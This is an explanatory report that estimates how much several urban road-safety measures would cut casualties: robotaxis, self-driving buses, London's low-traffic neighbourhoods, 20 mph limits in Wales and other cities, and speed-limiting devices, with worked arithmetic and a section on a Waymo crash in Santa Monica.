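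The argument compares averages, but a city deciding whether to keep a bus route needs to know how the total risk would change. If riders move to robotaxis while the bus keeps running, their risk is added to that of the bus. If the city withdraws the bus, the change depends on how many people it carried. Replacing a bus with five people aboard may change little, but replacing one with 60 would take about 43 cars at 1.4 people each. Including the miles they drive empty, those cars would travel about 80 miles for every mile the bus drove.

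In a 2014 Human Transit post, *no, autonomous cars will not “abolish transit” in dense cities*, Walker argued that driverless cars won't replace transit in dense cities because there is little room per person, and better driving doesn't change how much road a car takes up. Walker accepted that driverless taxis could replace buses in low-density suburbs, where transit agencies run nearly empty routes to give everyone some service. Death rates show a similar pattern, with transit's safety advantage largest on full vehicles in dense places and smallest on the suburban routes that robotaxis could most easily take over.

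Robotaxis can also take people to trains. By the central estimates, a ten-mile trip carries a risk of about 16 deaths per 100 million trips in a human-driven car and about 10 in a robotaxi. Travelling two miles by robotaxi to a station and eight by urban rail lowers the risk to about 3.6. The benefit depends on attracting people who now drive the whole way, and it disappears if the robotaxi replaces a walk or a feeder bus with spare seats.

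Buses could be self-driving too. Several metros, including Vancouver's and some Paris lines, already run without drivers on their own tracks, but the technology is less developed for buses in mixed traffic. A self-driving bus service near Edinburgh carried passengers from 2023 until early 2025 with staff aboard, and closed for lack of riders. At the American rate of 3.4 deaths per 100 million bus-miles, a driverless fleet would need to cover about 90 million miles without a death to show it was safer than human bus drivers, far more than any bus trial has covered.

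Self-driving buses would save few people through better driving alone, because collisions involving buses killed only 85 people in the United States in 2025. Their lower running costs could matter more. Readers who commented on Walker's 2014 post guessed that removing the driver would cut the cost of running a bus by 30% to 40%, which would let the same budget pay for 43% to 67% more service. Whether the extra service saved lives would again depend on how many of the new riders had previously driven.

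Staff do more than drive, however. American bus riders suffered 505 major assaults in 2025, and a driver can at least call for help. Bus workers themselves suffered 379 major assaults that year, and the Federal Transit Administration has identified 133 incidents since 2014 in which a transit worker's fatigue played a part. An agency that removed its drivers would reduce some of these risks but might have to spend part of the savings on staff to deal with the others.

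## Estimating what removing through traffic from residential streets saves

A new bus route makes roads safer mainly by replacing car trips. Closing a residential area to through traffic reduces traffic on its streets even if nobody drives less, because drivers who were cutting through have to take another route. The effect on deaths and injuries across the city depends on where those drivers go and how many of the city's casualties happened on the closed streets before the change.

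### How a low-traffic neighbourhood works

Councils create these areas with modal filters, which are planters, bollards or cameras that stop motor vehicles at one point on a street but let people walk and cycle through. *Impacts of 2020 Low Traffic Neighbourhoods in London on Road Traffic Injuries* (Goodman, Furlong and colleagues, 2021) reports that filters in 14 places created two neighbourhoods in Walworth, south London. Residents and delivery vans can still reach every home there, but they can't drive in on one side and out on the other. Fire crews can unlock many of the bollards and drive past the cameras.

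Filters vary in strictness. A camera on Church Street in Stoke Newington restricts motor vehicles only from 7 a.m. to 7 p.m., and a scheme in South Fulham exempts everyone who lives in the borough. *Road Traffic Injuries and LTNs*, the analysis plan by Furlong, Armstrong and colleagues for the main London study, counts both as low-traffic neighbourhoods but excludes areas that have speed humps and lower speed limits without filters.

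Barcelona's superblocks apply the same idea to a grid. A typical superblock joins nine city blocks, keeps through traffic on the streets around the edge and gives much of the space inside to pedestrians. There is far less evidence on their safety. *25 years of providing evidence on road safety interventions* (Pérez, Santamariña-Rubio and colleagues, 2025) lists ten measures that Barcelona's public health agency has evaluated since the late 1990s, and superblocks are not among them. The estimates below therefore all come from London.

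### The main London study

Between 2015 and 2024, London boroughs created 113 low-traffic neighbourhoods and later removed 27, usually after protests or a change of political leadership. Furlong, Fevyer and colleagues (2025), in *Low Traffic Neighbourhoods in London reduce road traffic injuries*, matched police injury records from January 2012 to June 2024 with individual sections of road between one junction and the next. London has more than 420,000 of these sections, averaging 48 metres in length.

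The study did not pair each neighbourhood with a similar one elsewhere. Each section of road served as its own control, and the rest of London's roads showed what would have happened anyway. In simplified form, the model is

expected injuries = the road's usual level × London's trend in that quarter × effect of the scheme

Suppose a group of streets had 100 injuries a year before the filters went in, and injuries elsewhere in London then fell by 10%. The model would predict 90 injuries a year on those streets without the filters. If there were 58.5, the estimated effect would be 58.5 ÷ 90 = 0.65, a 35% reduction. Permanent differences between streets, such as width or the number of shops, cancel out because the model compares changes in injuries rather than their levels. The effect of any other change made on the same streets at the same time as the filters would be included in the estimate.

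Inside the neighbourhoods, injuries fell by 35% (95% confidence interval 29% to 40%). The number of people killed or seriously injured fell by 37% (24% to 48%), an estimate with a wider interval because there were fewer such casualties. On boundary roads, all injuries changed by −2% (−5% to +2%), and deaths and serious injuries by 0% (−7% to +8%). Injuries to cyclists and motorcyclists fell there, while those to pedestrians and people in other motor vehicles did not change.

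According to road.cc, the researchers estimated that more than 600 injuries were prevented in total, including about 100 deaths and serious injuries. They estimated that another 116 people would have avoided injury if the 27 schemes had stayed in place.

After a council removed the filters, injuries rose back to their earlier level. This is strong evidence that the filters caused the reduction, because any other cause would have had to reverse at the same time. However, it is based on a small number of injuries. In their plan, Furlong and colleagues expected too few injuries for a robust analysis of removed schemes, and intended to report only the total for all severities.

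The benefit was smaller in outer London schemes introduced since 2020. Results for outer London were also weaker in a related study of junctions, described below. Distance from the centre cannot fully explain this, because the largest reported reduction was in Waltham Forest, an outer borough. The recent outer schemes may have had less through traffic to remove, or fewer other improvements alongside the filters.

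### Why earlier estimates were larger

Two earlier studies, which shared some researchers, had found bigger effects. *The Impact of Introducing Low Traffic Neighbourhoods on Road Traffic Injuries* (Laverty, Aldred and Goodman, 2021) examined the Waltham Forest schemes of 2015 and 2016. Goodman and colleagues examined 72 schemes from the first months of the pandemic, comparing October to December 2020 with the same months of 2018 and 2019.

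| Schemes | Casualties inside, before and after | Change inside, relative to other roads | Change on boundary roads, relative to other roads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waltham Forest, 2015–16 | 51 to 18 | 69% fewer (47% to 82%) | 1% more (11% fewer to 16% more) |
| 72 London schemes, 2020 | 81 to 35 | 49% fewer (26% to 65%) | 5% more (5% fewer to 16% more) |
| 113 London schemes, 2015–24 | Not comparable | 35% fewer (29% to 40%) | 2% fewer (5% fewer to 2% more) |

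The ranges in the first two rows are approximate and based on the published counts. The 2020 range includes 35%, so chance alone could explain why that estimate was higher. The Waltham Forest range excludes 35%, which suggests that those schemes worked better than average. The borough had money for a larger programme and added crossings and cycle tracks on several boundary roads at the same time, whereas many of the 2020 schemes were quick emergency measures with little besides the filters.

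The 2020 estimate also comes from three months when Londoners' travel patterns were unusual. Pedestrian casualties inside the schemes fell from 30 to 3, a drop unlikely to be repeated in a normal year, while cyclist casualties barely changed, from 18 to 17.

Part of the difference may come from how the studies defined the area inside a scheme. Both earlier studies left out casualties within 25 metres of the edge, while the main study counts side streets up to their ends, where filters appear to have less effect. Its average also includes part-time schemes and schemes with many exemptions. For a city planning ordinary filters on ordinary streets, 35% is the better starting point, and the Waltham Forest figure shows what a well-funded programme might achieve.

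### Regression to the mean

If a council treats the streets with the most casualties, casualties there will usually fall even if the treatment does nothing. Casualties in a small area vary a lot by chance, so the places with the worst records in any year include many that were unlucky and tend to have fewer casualties the next year. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

Suppose a city has 1,000 neighbourhoods, each with a long-run average of four injuries a year. By chance, about 110 of them will have seven or more in a given year, with an average of 7.8. If the council puts planters in those 110 and the planters have no effect, injuries there will still fall to an average of about four the next year. A before-and-after comparison would show a reduction of almost half, as large as the one found in the study of the 2020 schemes.

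A longer baseline removes most of the false reduction. If the council had still chosen the streets because of one bad year but compared the result with the average of eight years, the false reduction would be about a tenth. Comparing with other roads doesn't help unless those roads had an equally bad year.

This problem seems minor in London. The main study has a baseline of more than three years before the first scheme and about eight before the schemes of 2020. Boroughs introduced the 2020 schemes quickly, with government money meant to encourage walking and cycling, so a bad year for casualties was not the main reason for choosing the streets. Goodman and colleagues found no sign that casualties on those streets had already been changing differently from those in the rest of London between 2018 and 2019. The rise in casualties after schemes were removed is even harder to explain this way,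 because a street that had merely returned to its normal level would have stayed there.

A campaign group's analysis of three schemes in Cowley, Oxford, needs more caution. The analysis, reported in Thomas's *Low Traffic Neighbourhood Areas halving the number of road crashes* (2024), compares 2022 and 2023 with 2015 to 2019, so it does not separate the schemes' effect from anything else that changed over those years. In London, for example, casualties on roads far from any scheme fell by 16% between the two periods that Goodman and colleagues compared. Later research on two Oxford schemes also found fewer casualties, according to road.cc's *Low Traffic Neighbourhoods cut pollution, reduce road traffic casualties* (2026), so the Cowley schemes plausibly reduced crashes, but the size of the reduction is uncertain.

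### Where the traffic goes

Transport for London's *The impacts of Low Traffic Neighbourhoods in London* (2024) reports a median of 650 motor vehicles a day on streets inside the schemes, down from 1,200. Traffic fell on 74% of those streets. The median on boundary roads did not change.

These figures come from *Changes in motor traffic inside London's LTNs and on boundary roads* (2023), a review of traffic counts published by the climate charity Possible. Rachel Aldred, one of the researchers, told Cycling Industry News that the average fall on an internal road was about ten times the average rise on a boundary road, after allowing for background trends. Aldred calls the difference "traffic evaporation", meaning that some trips are no longer made by car. The ratio is an average per road, though, and one boundary road may take the traffic from several streets. To check for evaporation, a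 planner should compare the total cut-through traffic removed with the total rise on the roads around the scheme.

The same reasoning applies to a check that Possible's *Your questions answered on our LTN report* suggests. If a neighbourhood loses 1,000 vehicles a day, the scheme can hardly have caused a boundary road to gain 2,500. The check works only if the 1,000 is the total for the whole neighbourhood, not the figure for a single street.

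Background trends can distort these estimates in both directions. In late 2020, the councils' reports showed a median fall in traffic of 42% inside 14 schemes, when traffic on London's largest roads was down 13% anyway. Traffic on boundary roads was down by only 6%, which could be a sign of displacement. But Goodman and colleagues think traffic on smaller main roads had probably fallen less than on the largest ones, which would make 6% fairly normal.

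Casualties provide a more direct test. Before the 2020 schemes, boundary roads had 664 casualties in an average October to December, about eight times the 81 inside the scheme areas. A 35% reduction inside would mean 28 fewer casualties, and a rise of only 4.3% on the boundary roads would cancel it.

The Waltham Forest study could not have detected such a rise, since its results are compatible with boundary casualties going up by as much as 16%. The main study is precise enough to detect one. Its best estimate is a small fall, and its interval ends at a 2% rise, which would cancel about half of the saving inside. The evidence is weaker for deaths and serious injuries, where the interval extends to an 8% rise. If deaths and serious injuries are divided between the two kinds of road in the same proportion, a 4.5% rise on boundary roads would cancel a 37% reduction inside. No change on boundary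 roads is still the most likely result, but the data don't rule out that some of the most serious harm moved there.

Comparing junctions can separate the effect of the filters from that of other changes on a main road. Before a scheme, cars turn in and out of side streets across the path of cyclists and motorcyclists. *Removing Through-traffic on Minor Roads Reduces Road Danger at Junctions* (Furlong, Fevyer and colleagues, 2025) compared 790 junctions where a filtered side street meets a boundary road with 1,566 junctions on the same kind of road where the side streets had no filters. Casualties fell by 14% (range 8% to 21%) at the filtered side streets and barely changed at the others (+0.6%, range −5% to +7%). If better crossings or repaving had made the main roads safer, both groups should have improved.

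The results were less reassuring in outer London, where casualties at filtered junctions fell by only 6%, which could be chance, and those at the other boundary junctions rose by 10%, with a range from a 1% fall to a 22% rise. More than twice as many casualties happen at these other boundary junctions, so a real 10% rise there would outweigh the fall at filtered junctions. This is one of many subgroups in the study, and the difference between places was on the edge of statistical significance. Still, a city with suburban streets would do better to measure its own boundary roads than to rely on the London average.

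Displaced traffic may also move to roads beyond the nearest main road. The main study treats those roads as controls, so it would miss any casualties the traffic caused there. These casualties would barely change the 35% estimate, because the controls cover more than 19,000 km of road and the neighbourhoods only about 720 km.

### Whether residents drive less

People who live inside a scheme may drive less, since short car trips take longer and walking or cycling feels safer. Researchers compared residents of four schemes in Lambeth, south London, with residents of control areas. Driving by the scheme residents fell by 6%, or about 1.3 km a day, according to Imperial College London's *Low traffic neighbourhoods in London cut daily driving among residents by 1.3km*. This is a net figure, so residents gave up more driving than any detours around the filters added. In Waltham Forest, car ownership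 among residents fell by 6% between 2015 and 2019.

These reductions matter for safety because people drive less on main roads too, but they are small. About 4% of Londoners lived in the 72 schemes introduced in 2020, and if all of them drove 6% less, driving by Londoners would fall by about 0.24%.

Inside the neighbourhoods, traffic fell by roughly 46% on the median street, and injuries fell by 35%. If the two figures are comparable, injuries per vehicle-mile rose by about a fifth, and the saving came entirely from having fewer vehicles. Such a rise would not be surprising, since more people walk and cycle on quiet streets. In Waltham Forest, however, traffic fell by 56% and injuries by 69%, so injuries per vehicle-mile fell. *Cycling injury risk in London* (Aldred, Goodman and colleagues, 2018) provides some evidence from outside these schemes that less traffic reduces injuries. It found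 that a cyclist's odds of injury were lower where there was less motor traffic.

### Objections to the schemes

Filters make some car journeys longer, which a study of road casualties does not measure. The longer journeys are hardest on people who cannot walk or cycle instead, including many disabled people. The University of Westminster's *Low Traffic Neighbourhoods in London Research Study* cites interviews by Transport for All, a disabled people's organisation, in which participants described both benefits and harms. Possible points out that disabled pedestrians are four to five times as likely as others to be injured by a driver, so disabled people are among those who gain most from quieter streets. This doesn't help someone whose trip to hospital now takes ten minutes longer. Councils can exempt individual vehicles from filters enforced by cameras, but not from planters.

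Another complaint is that the schemes favour people on side streets at the expense of those on main roads. *Beyond the Bollards*, by researchers from Oxford Brookes University, found that East Oxford residents inside the schemes were pleased with the quieter streets, while people on boundary roads often worried about extra traffic and pollution. The London casualty figures do not show that main roads generally became more dangerous, and people in deprived areas were 2.5 times as likely as people in less deprived ones to live inside a scheme from 2020. But an average can hide roads that got worse, and traffic did increase on some of Waltham Forest's boundary roads. Even where main roads are unchanged, the arrangement is unequal because the people living on them get little of the benefit.

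Verlinghieri, Larrington-Spencer and colleagues (2025), in *Can mixed methods help*, studied why residents' sense of congestion can differ from traffic counts. They argue that concern depends on public discussion of the schemes as well as on traffic volumes, and that counts miss some of what matters to residents. A council can address part of the complaint by building crossings and cycle tracks on the boundary roads, as Waltham Forest did.

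Critics also worry that the schemes delay emergency vehicles. According to Transport for London, fire engines' response times did not change inside the schemes introduced since 2020 or inside those in Waltham Forest, and may have improved slightly on Waltham Forest's boundary roads. These studies do not show whether ambulances are delayed, and average response times can miss a delay caused by one badly placed bollard.

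Nearly all the London research comes from a small group of academics, some of whom support such schemes. Goodman, for example, reports volunteering occasionally with local groups that promote healthy streets and safe routes to school. The injury records are public, so anyone can repeat the calculation.

### The citywide saving

The saving for a whole city is

share of casualties prevented = effect inside × share of casualties on minor streets × share of those streets covered

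Furlong and colleagues estimate the effect at 35%. In the Waltham Forest study, 16,003 of the 58,858 casualties in the rest of outer London between January 2012 and August 2015, or 27%, were on minor roads away from junctions with main roads. The schemes, including those since removed, cover about 710 km of minor roads, or 4% of London's 17,500 km.

Multiplying 0.35 by 0.27 and 0.04 gives 0.4%. London's casualty counts give a similar result. In three months before the 2020 schemes, the streets inside them had 81 of the city's roughly 7,900 casualties, or 1.0%, and 35% of that is also about 0.4%. The estimate changes a good deal with coverage and the effect a city expects.

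| Share of minor streets covered | Effect of 20% (weak schemes) | Effect of 35% (main study) | Effect of 69% (Waltham Forest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4%, as in London | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| 25% | 1.4% | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| 50% | 2.7% | 4.8% | 9.4% |
| 100% | 5.4% | 9.5% | 18.8% |

The 20% column is an assumption for suburbs like those where the newer London schemes had less effect. The bottom row is an upper limit, because some minor streets have no through traffic to remove and others are bus routes. A city that starts with the streets most used as shortcuts should do better than the table shows for its coverage.

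Changes in casualties on boundary roads could alter these estimates as much as anything inside the schemes. Based on casualty counts from before the 2020 schemes, a 2% fall on boundary roads would raise the citywide saving from 0.4% to about 0.5%, while a 2% rise would lower it to 0.2%. Residents driving less could also reduce casualties on roads further away. If casualties fell in proportion to driving, the 0.24% cut in driving would prevent more than half as many casualties as the schemes prevent inside them, although the boundary-road figures would already include part of this reduction.

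The maximum possible reduction is smaller for deaths. In the United States, 21% of urban road deaths are on collectors and local streets. Applying the 37% reduction to all of these streets would prevent about 8% of urban deaths, or four a year in the invented city with 50 deaths a year. At London's coverage of 4%, the same city would prevent about one death every six years. The 37% comes from deaths and serious injuries combined in a European city with slower traffic, so these estimates assume that it also holds for deaths alone and on American streets.

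## Estimating what lower speeds on residential streets save

Lower speeds make each car less dangerous, whereas closing a neighbourhood to through traffic reduces the number of cars on its streets. A city can also lower speeds in far more places at once. London's low-traffic neighbourhoods reached 4% of its minor streets in about nine years, while Wales lowered the limit on about 12,000 km of road on a single day in 2023.

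### Why speed matters twice

A car's stopping distance is the distance it travels while the driver reacts to a hazard plus the distance it travels while braking. The reaction distance grows in proportion to speed, and the braking distance grows with the square of speed. The Highway Code, the official British guide for road users, gives a stopping distance of 12 metres at 20 mph (6 reacting and 6 braking) and 23 metres at 30 mph (9 and 14).

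If a child steps out 12 metres ahead, a driver at 20 mph stops just in time. A driver at 30 mph travels 9 metres before braking and hits the child at about 26 mph. The Highway Code assumes a reaction time of about two-thirds of a second, which is quick for someone taken by surprise. If both drivers take 1.5 seconds to react, the one at 20 mph needs 19.5 metres to stop, and the one at 30 mph travels that far before starting to brake.

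Speed also affects how likely a pedestrian is to die when hit by a car. Hussain and colleagues (2019) pooled earlier studies of pedestrians hit by vehicles and estimated that the risk of death is 5% at an impact speed of 30 km/h (19 mph), 10% at 37 km/h (23 mph) and 50% at 59 km/h (37 mph). On that curve, the risk is about 6% at 20 mph and 25% at 30 mph. These figures are averages over many kinds of people and vehicles. At the same speed, older people are more likely to die, and tall pickups and SUVs, which are common in the United States, do more harm than low cars.

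### From average speed to deaths

Councils measure the average speed on a street, not the speed of each impact, so they need a rule that links the average to casualties. The best known is the power model of the Swedish researcher Göran Nilsson:

casualties after ÷ casualties before = (average speed after ÷ average speed before)ⁿ

Nilsson set the exponent n at 2 for injury crashes and 4 for fatal ones. Rune Elvik of Norway's Institute of Transport Economics later re-estimated the exponents from a larger set of studies and got about 3 for deaths on urban roads, with a wide margin of error. The alternative is an exponential model, in which each 1 mph reduction in average speed cuts casualties by the same percentage whatever the starting speed. Hayward cites a British rule of this kind from 2000 in *Turns out the 20mph limit was great*, which gives 6% fewer casualties per 1 mph reduction on urban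 roads.

The table applies these rules to the fall in average speed on monitored roads in Wales, from 28.5 to 25.2 mph.

| Outcome | Rule | Predicted fall |
|---|---|---|
| All casualties | 6% per 1 mph | 18% |
| Injury crashes | Power model, n = 2 | 22% |
| Deaths, urban exponent | Power model, n = 3 | 31% |
| Deaths, original exponent | Power model, n = 4 | 39% |

The gap between the two estimates for deaths roughly shows how uncertain the rule is. An average speed also doesn't show which drivers slowed down. Taking 10 mph off the fastest tenth of drivers probably saves more lives than taking 1 mph off everybody, though both lower the average by the same amount.

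### Humps, raised crossings and narrower lanes

Physical measures slow drivers who would ignore a sign. A hump or raised crossing jolts a car that takes it too fast, and a narrower lane makes driving fast feel unsafe. Drivers speed up again between humps, so the humps have to be close together.

Elvik's 2001 meta-analysis combined 33 studies of area-wide traffic-calming schemes. Injury crashes fell by about 15% overall, about 25% on residential streets and about 10% on main roads. Many of these schemes also diverted through traffic onto the main roads and improved those roads to handle it, so the 25% fall is not the effect of slower driving alone.

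Grundy and colleagues (2009) found a larger effect in their study of London's 20 mph zones with physical measures from 1986 to 2006. After allowing for the general downward trend, casualties fell by 42% inside the zones (95% confidence interval 36% to 48%). They also fell by 8% in adjacent areas, with no sign that casualties had shifted there from the zones. Boroughs often put these zones where casualties had been high, so regression to the mean is a greater risk here than for the low-traffic neighbourhoods of 2020, though the long study period limits it.

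A 1996 TRL review helps explain why the London figure is so high. Average speeds in British 20 mph zones had fallen by about 9 mph. If each 1 mph reduction cuts casualties by 6%, that alone would cut them by 43%. Traffic had also fallen by about a quarter, so some of the benefit came from having fewer cars. For a city planning humps on ordinary streets, Elvik's 25% is a cautious estimate and Grundy's 42% is an optimistic one.

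### Signs alone

Speed limit signs cost far less than humps but reduce speeds less. A 2018 evaluation for the Department for Transport found that 20 mph limits without physical measures had lowered the median speed on English residential streets by less than 1 mph. The size of the area covered seems to matter too. A review quoted by Senedd Research, the Welsh parliament's research service, found that lowering the limit on 76 city-centre streets in Belfast in 2016 had little effect on speeds, crashes or casualties, while a city-wide limit in Edinburgh significantly reduced all three.

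Wales went furthest, lowering the default limit on restricted roads from 30 to 20 mph on 17 September 2023. These are mostly residential or busy pedestrian streets with street lights. Transport for Wales' *Vehicle speed monitoring data* covers 38 sites on main through roads, nearly all without humps or similar obstacles, and about 6 million vehicles in each monitoring period.

| Period | Average speed | Share of vehicles at or below 24 mph |
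|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 (30 mph limit) | 28.5 mph | 22.6% |
| Winter 2023/24 | 24.5 mph | 57.9% |
| Summer 2024 | 25.1 mph | 52.3% |
| Winter 2024/25 | 24.9 mph | 53.8% |
| Summer 2025 | 25.2 mph | 51.5% |

Most drivers still break the limit, and speeds have gradually risen since the first winter. But the 3.3 mph reduction is several times the English one, probably because traffic on these through roads was already faster. The figures may not apply to quiet side streets, where many people were already driving slowly.

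Average speed at five sites in Wrexham fell from 29.6 mph to about 25 mph under a lower speed limit. When the limit went back to 30 mph in 2025, the average rose from 25.5 to 27.9 mph within weeks. This is good evidence that the signs for the lower limit were slowing drivers, although it comes from two weeks of data in one town.

### What happened to casualties in Wales

Senedd Research's *What impact has 20mph had on road safety in Wales?* (2026) compares the year to June 2023 with the calendar year 2024. It combines 20 and 30 mph roads because most of these roads in Wales changed from 30 to 20 mph.

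| Roads | Change in injury crashes | Change in casualties |
|---|---|---|
| Wales, 20 and 30 mph | −22.5% | −23.8% |
| Wales, all other limits | −0.2% | +4.4% |
| England, 20 and 30 mph | −4.7% | −5.2% |
| Scotland, 20 and 30 mph | +1.5% | +3.1% |

Casualties on the Welsh roads fell by 20% relative to similar roads in England, 26% relative to Scotland and 27% relative to faster roads in Wales. These falls are about the size that the speed rules predicted from slower traffic, 18% to 22%. People in cars benefited as well as people on foot. Nation.Cymru's *Biggest fall in road casualties among drivers and passengers* (2026) reports about 400 fewer drivers and passengers killed or injured on these roads in 2024–25 than in 2022–23.

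Slower impacts should reduce deaths and serious injuries by more than slight injuries, yet the number of people killed or seriously injured on these roads fell by only 11%. One police force, Dyfed-Powys, switched in 2023 to a recording system that classes more injuries as serious. After adjusting for this, the fall is 17%, which is still smaller than the fall in all casualties. Chance could explain the gap, or the drivers who cause the worst crashes may be the ones who ignore the new limit.

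Later figures are mixed. The Welsh Government counted 1,469 injury crashes on 20 and 30 mph roads in 2025, 2% more than in 2024 but 22% fewer than in 2022. Its totals imply that crashes on faster roads rose by about 8% between 2022 and 2025. In October 2026 ministers welcomed a 35% fall in casualties on 20 and 30 mph roads, from 584 in April to June 2023 to 378 in the same months of 2026 (Browning, 2026, *Welsh road casualties fall 35% on 20mph and 30mph roads*).

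The 35% almost certainly overstates the effect of the limit. Casualties on all Welsh roads fell by 20% in the year to that quarter, when the default limit did not change, so something else also reduced them. Casualties on all Welsh roads were 25% lower in that quarter than in 2023, a larger fall than the slower roads could have produced alone. Casualties must therefore also have fallen on the roads left out of the policy. Lee Waters, the former minister who introduced it, told Browning that they had not, which was true in 2024 but not in that quarter.

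Some of the drop could also reflect drivers switching to faster roads, but Wales has no official count of traffic by speed limit that would show this. According to the Welsh Government (2026), an independent evaluator was due to start examining in October 2026 whether the available traffic data are good enough, and the final evaluation will not appear until 2029.

The party Reform, which opposes the limit, pointed to the 1,361 people killed or seriously injured in Wales in 2025 (Peters, 2026, *Reform wants Wales's 20mph limit scrapped*). That total covers every road, including the 60 mph roads that account for 37% of fatal and serious crashes, and the change in police recording inflates it relative to earlier years. The Welsh parliament rejected Reform's motion to scrap the limit by 51 votes to 37 (Groves, 2026, *Senedd Members reject Reform bid to scrap 20mph speed limits*).

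A sounder objection is that slower driving makes journeys take longer. PJA (2025), a transport consultancy that supports the policy, cites a study that put the increase at about two minutes on a typical journey. Across a whole country that adds up to a lot of time, and a city should weigh the lost time against the casualties avoided.

### Bologna and Helsinki

Bologna introduced a 30 km/h limit on 70% of its municipal roads in January 2024 and also began redesigning streets, according to the EU Urban Mobility Observatory's *Bologna targets slower speeds for safer streets* (2025). In the first year, crashes were 13.1% below the average for 2022 and 2023, and 269 fewer people were injured. Ten people died, compared with 18 in 2023 and 21 in 2022, and for the first time in at least 33 years none was a pedestrian. These figures are from Domus' *In Bologna, a 30 km/h limit is reducing road accidents*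 (2025).

Italy's road deaths fell by only 0.3% in 2024, according to *Road accidents 2024* (2025) from Istat, the national statistics office, so a national trend does not explain Bologna's result. Chance might explain part of it. If the underlying risk had not changed, a year with ten or fewer deaths would follow 39 deaths in total over two years about one time in 30. The 13% fall in crashes is a better guide to the effect because it is based on much larger numbers, but it comes from a single year and a simple before-and-after comparison, and the city was also changing its streets at the time.

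In January 2026 a regional court annulled Rome's 30 km/h limit because the city had not justified it street by street, according to the European Transport Safety Council's *Rome looks forward to safer streets with 30 km/h speed limits* (2026). The mayor promised to continue with the policy, and the city began drafting a new order with reasons for each road. A default limit is cheap and quick partly because it avoids that work, so the savings depend on whether national law allows one.

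Helsinki, a city of about 690,000 people, went a full year without a road death up to July 2025. Officials there credited many factors, including street redesign, camera enforcement and better public transport, and named lower speed limits among the most important. More than half of the city's streets have a 30 km/h limit. Because Helsinki made all these changes over decades, we can't tell from its record how much each one contributed. A year without deaths is also partly luck, since a city that averages three a year will have none in about one year in 20. Still, a city of Helsinki's size would have about 30 deaths a year at the EU's average rate, and its normal level is clearly far below that.

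### Self-driving cars and the speed limit

Waymo's cars are designed to keep to the posted limit. In KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, William Riggs of the University of San Francisco contrasted them with the many human drivers who speed in school zones. A self-driving car therefore gives a residential street the benefit of a lower limit without speed humps or police, but only if the city has set one.

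The benefit depends on the share of traffic that is self-driving. Suppose human drivers average 25.2 mph on a 20 mph road, as in Wales, and self-driving cars drive at exactly 20 mph. If self-driving cars make up a generous 2% of traffic, the average speed falls by 0.1 mph, and the 6% rule gives 0.6% fewer casualties. If every car were self-driving, the average would fall by 5.2 mph and casualties by 28%, from the lower speed alone.

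A self-driving car that keeps to the limit may also slow the cars behind it, since on a street with one lane each way their drivers can usually only slow down or overtake. If each self-driving car held two others to 20 mph, the 0.6% would become about 1.9%. The figure of two cars is made up for illustration. Waymo's safety data cover crashes, not the speed of the traffic behind its cars, but a city could use ordinary roadside speed counters to compare vehicles that follow a robotaxi with vehicles that do not.

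### The Santa Monica crash

On 23 January 2026 an empty Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during morning drop-off. She had got out of the last of five queuing cars and crossed quickly between it and a large SUV. The Waymo was doing 17 mph in a 25 mph zone, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). She had minor injuries and did not need an ambulance.

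Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) reports that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it touched her. According to the company's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. At the Highway Code's rate of braking, slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes about 3.8 metres, and slowing to 14 mph takes about 1.4 metres. A car travelling at 17 mph covers the 2.4-metre difference in about a third of a second, so Waymo's claim implies that its car began to brake that much sooner than an attentive person would have.

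The starting speed mattered more. Over a given distance, braking at a constant rate takes the same amount off the square of a car's speed, whatever its starting speed. The Waymo slowed from 17 to 6 mph, which took 253 off the square (289 − 36). At 15 mph the square is only 225, so the Waymo would have stopped before it reached the girl if she had appeared at the same distance. A human driver at the legal 25 mph, reacting as fast as Waymo's modelled human, would have reached her before starting to brake. The risk of death at that speed is about one in eight on the curve of Hussain and colleagues.

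The 15 mph case uses the speed limit of a school zone that ended about 40 feet before the crash site. The NTSB has not reported the Waymo's speed inside that zone, so the car could have kept to 15 mph there and sped up gently afterwards, or it could have been over the limit. NHTSA (2026) opened its own investigation five days after the crash to examine whether the car had been cautious enough near a school at drop-off time and had kept to the posted limits. The NTSB's account gives no impact speed or probable cause, so the 6 mph and 14 mph remain Waymo's figures.

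Critics object to the comparison itself. Phil Koopman told Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) that a careful driver would have adapted to the chaos of school drop-off before any child appeared, or taken another route. His point fits the arithmetic, since driving 2 mph slower would have been enough. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser to NHTSA, asked Waymo to release its video. In June 2026 Waymo announced a new model of how a careful and competent human responds to conflicts in traffic, according to *Waymo says it built a better benchmark for comparing robotaxis to humans* (2026). A benchmark that starts when the child becomes visible will still leave out the decision that mattered most here, how fast to drive past a line of parked cars outside a school.

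### Speed-limiting devices in ordinary cars

Intelligent speed assistance can help human drivers keep to the speed limit. It uses a camera and a digital map to identify the limit, then warns the driver or cuts the engine's power. The European Union has required it in all new cars since July 2024, but manufacturers may choose a system that only warns, and drivers can override it or switch it off for the journey.

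How much speed-limiting devices save depends mostly on whether drivers can override them. In 2005, Carsten and Tate of the University of Leeds used speed models to estimate that a device no driver could override would prevent 20% of injury crashes and 37% of fatal crashes in Britain if every vehicle had one. New York City fitted devices to some of its own vehicles, and an evaluation found that drivers spent 64% less time at more than 11 mph over the limit, though city employees in city vehicles are easier to control than the public.

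These devices could spread much faster than robotaxis, since they add little to the price of a new car and don't require anyone to change how they travel. If 8% of cars were replaced each year, up to 40% would have one after five years. Carsten and Tate's estimate implies that this would cut injury crashes by about 8% if nobody could override the devices, or 2% if three-quarters of drivers switched them off. If robotaxis took over 2% of a city's driving, matched Waymo's 82% reduction and added no miles, they would prevent 1.6% of injury crashes.

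Robotaxis prevent many more crashes per mile, but speed-limiting devices cost less and reach more cars. So far, politicians have been unwilling to require devices that drivers cannot turn off.

### The citywide saving

The invented city has 50 road deaths a year. If they are split across road types as in urban America, about 10.5 are on collectors and local streets and 32.6 on arterials. The table shows what different measures would save if they covered every collector and local street.

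| Measure | Assumed cut in deaths | Deaths prevented per year |
|---|---|---|
| Signs, with the English effect (1 mph slower) | 10% | 1.1 |
| Signs, with the Welsh effect (3.3 mph slower) | 31% | 3.3 |
| Humps and similar, Elvik's residential figure | 25% | 2.6 |
| Humps and similar, Grundy's London figure | 42% | 4.4 |

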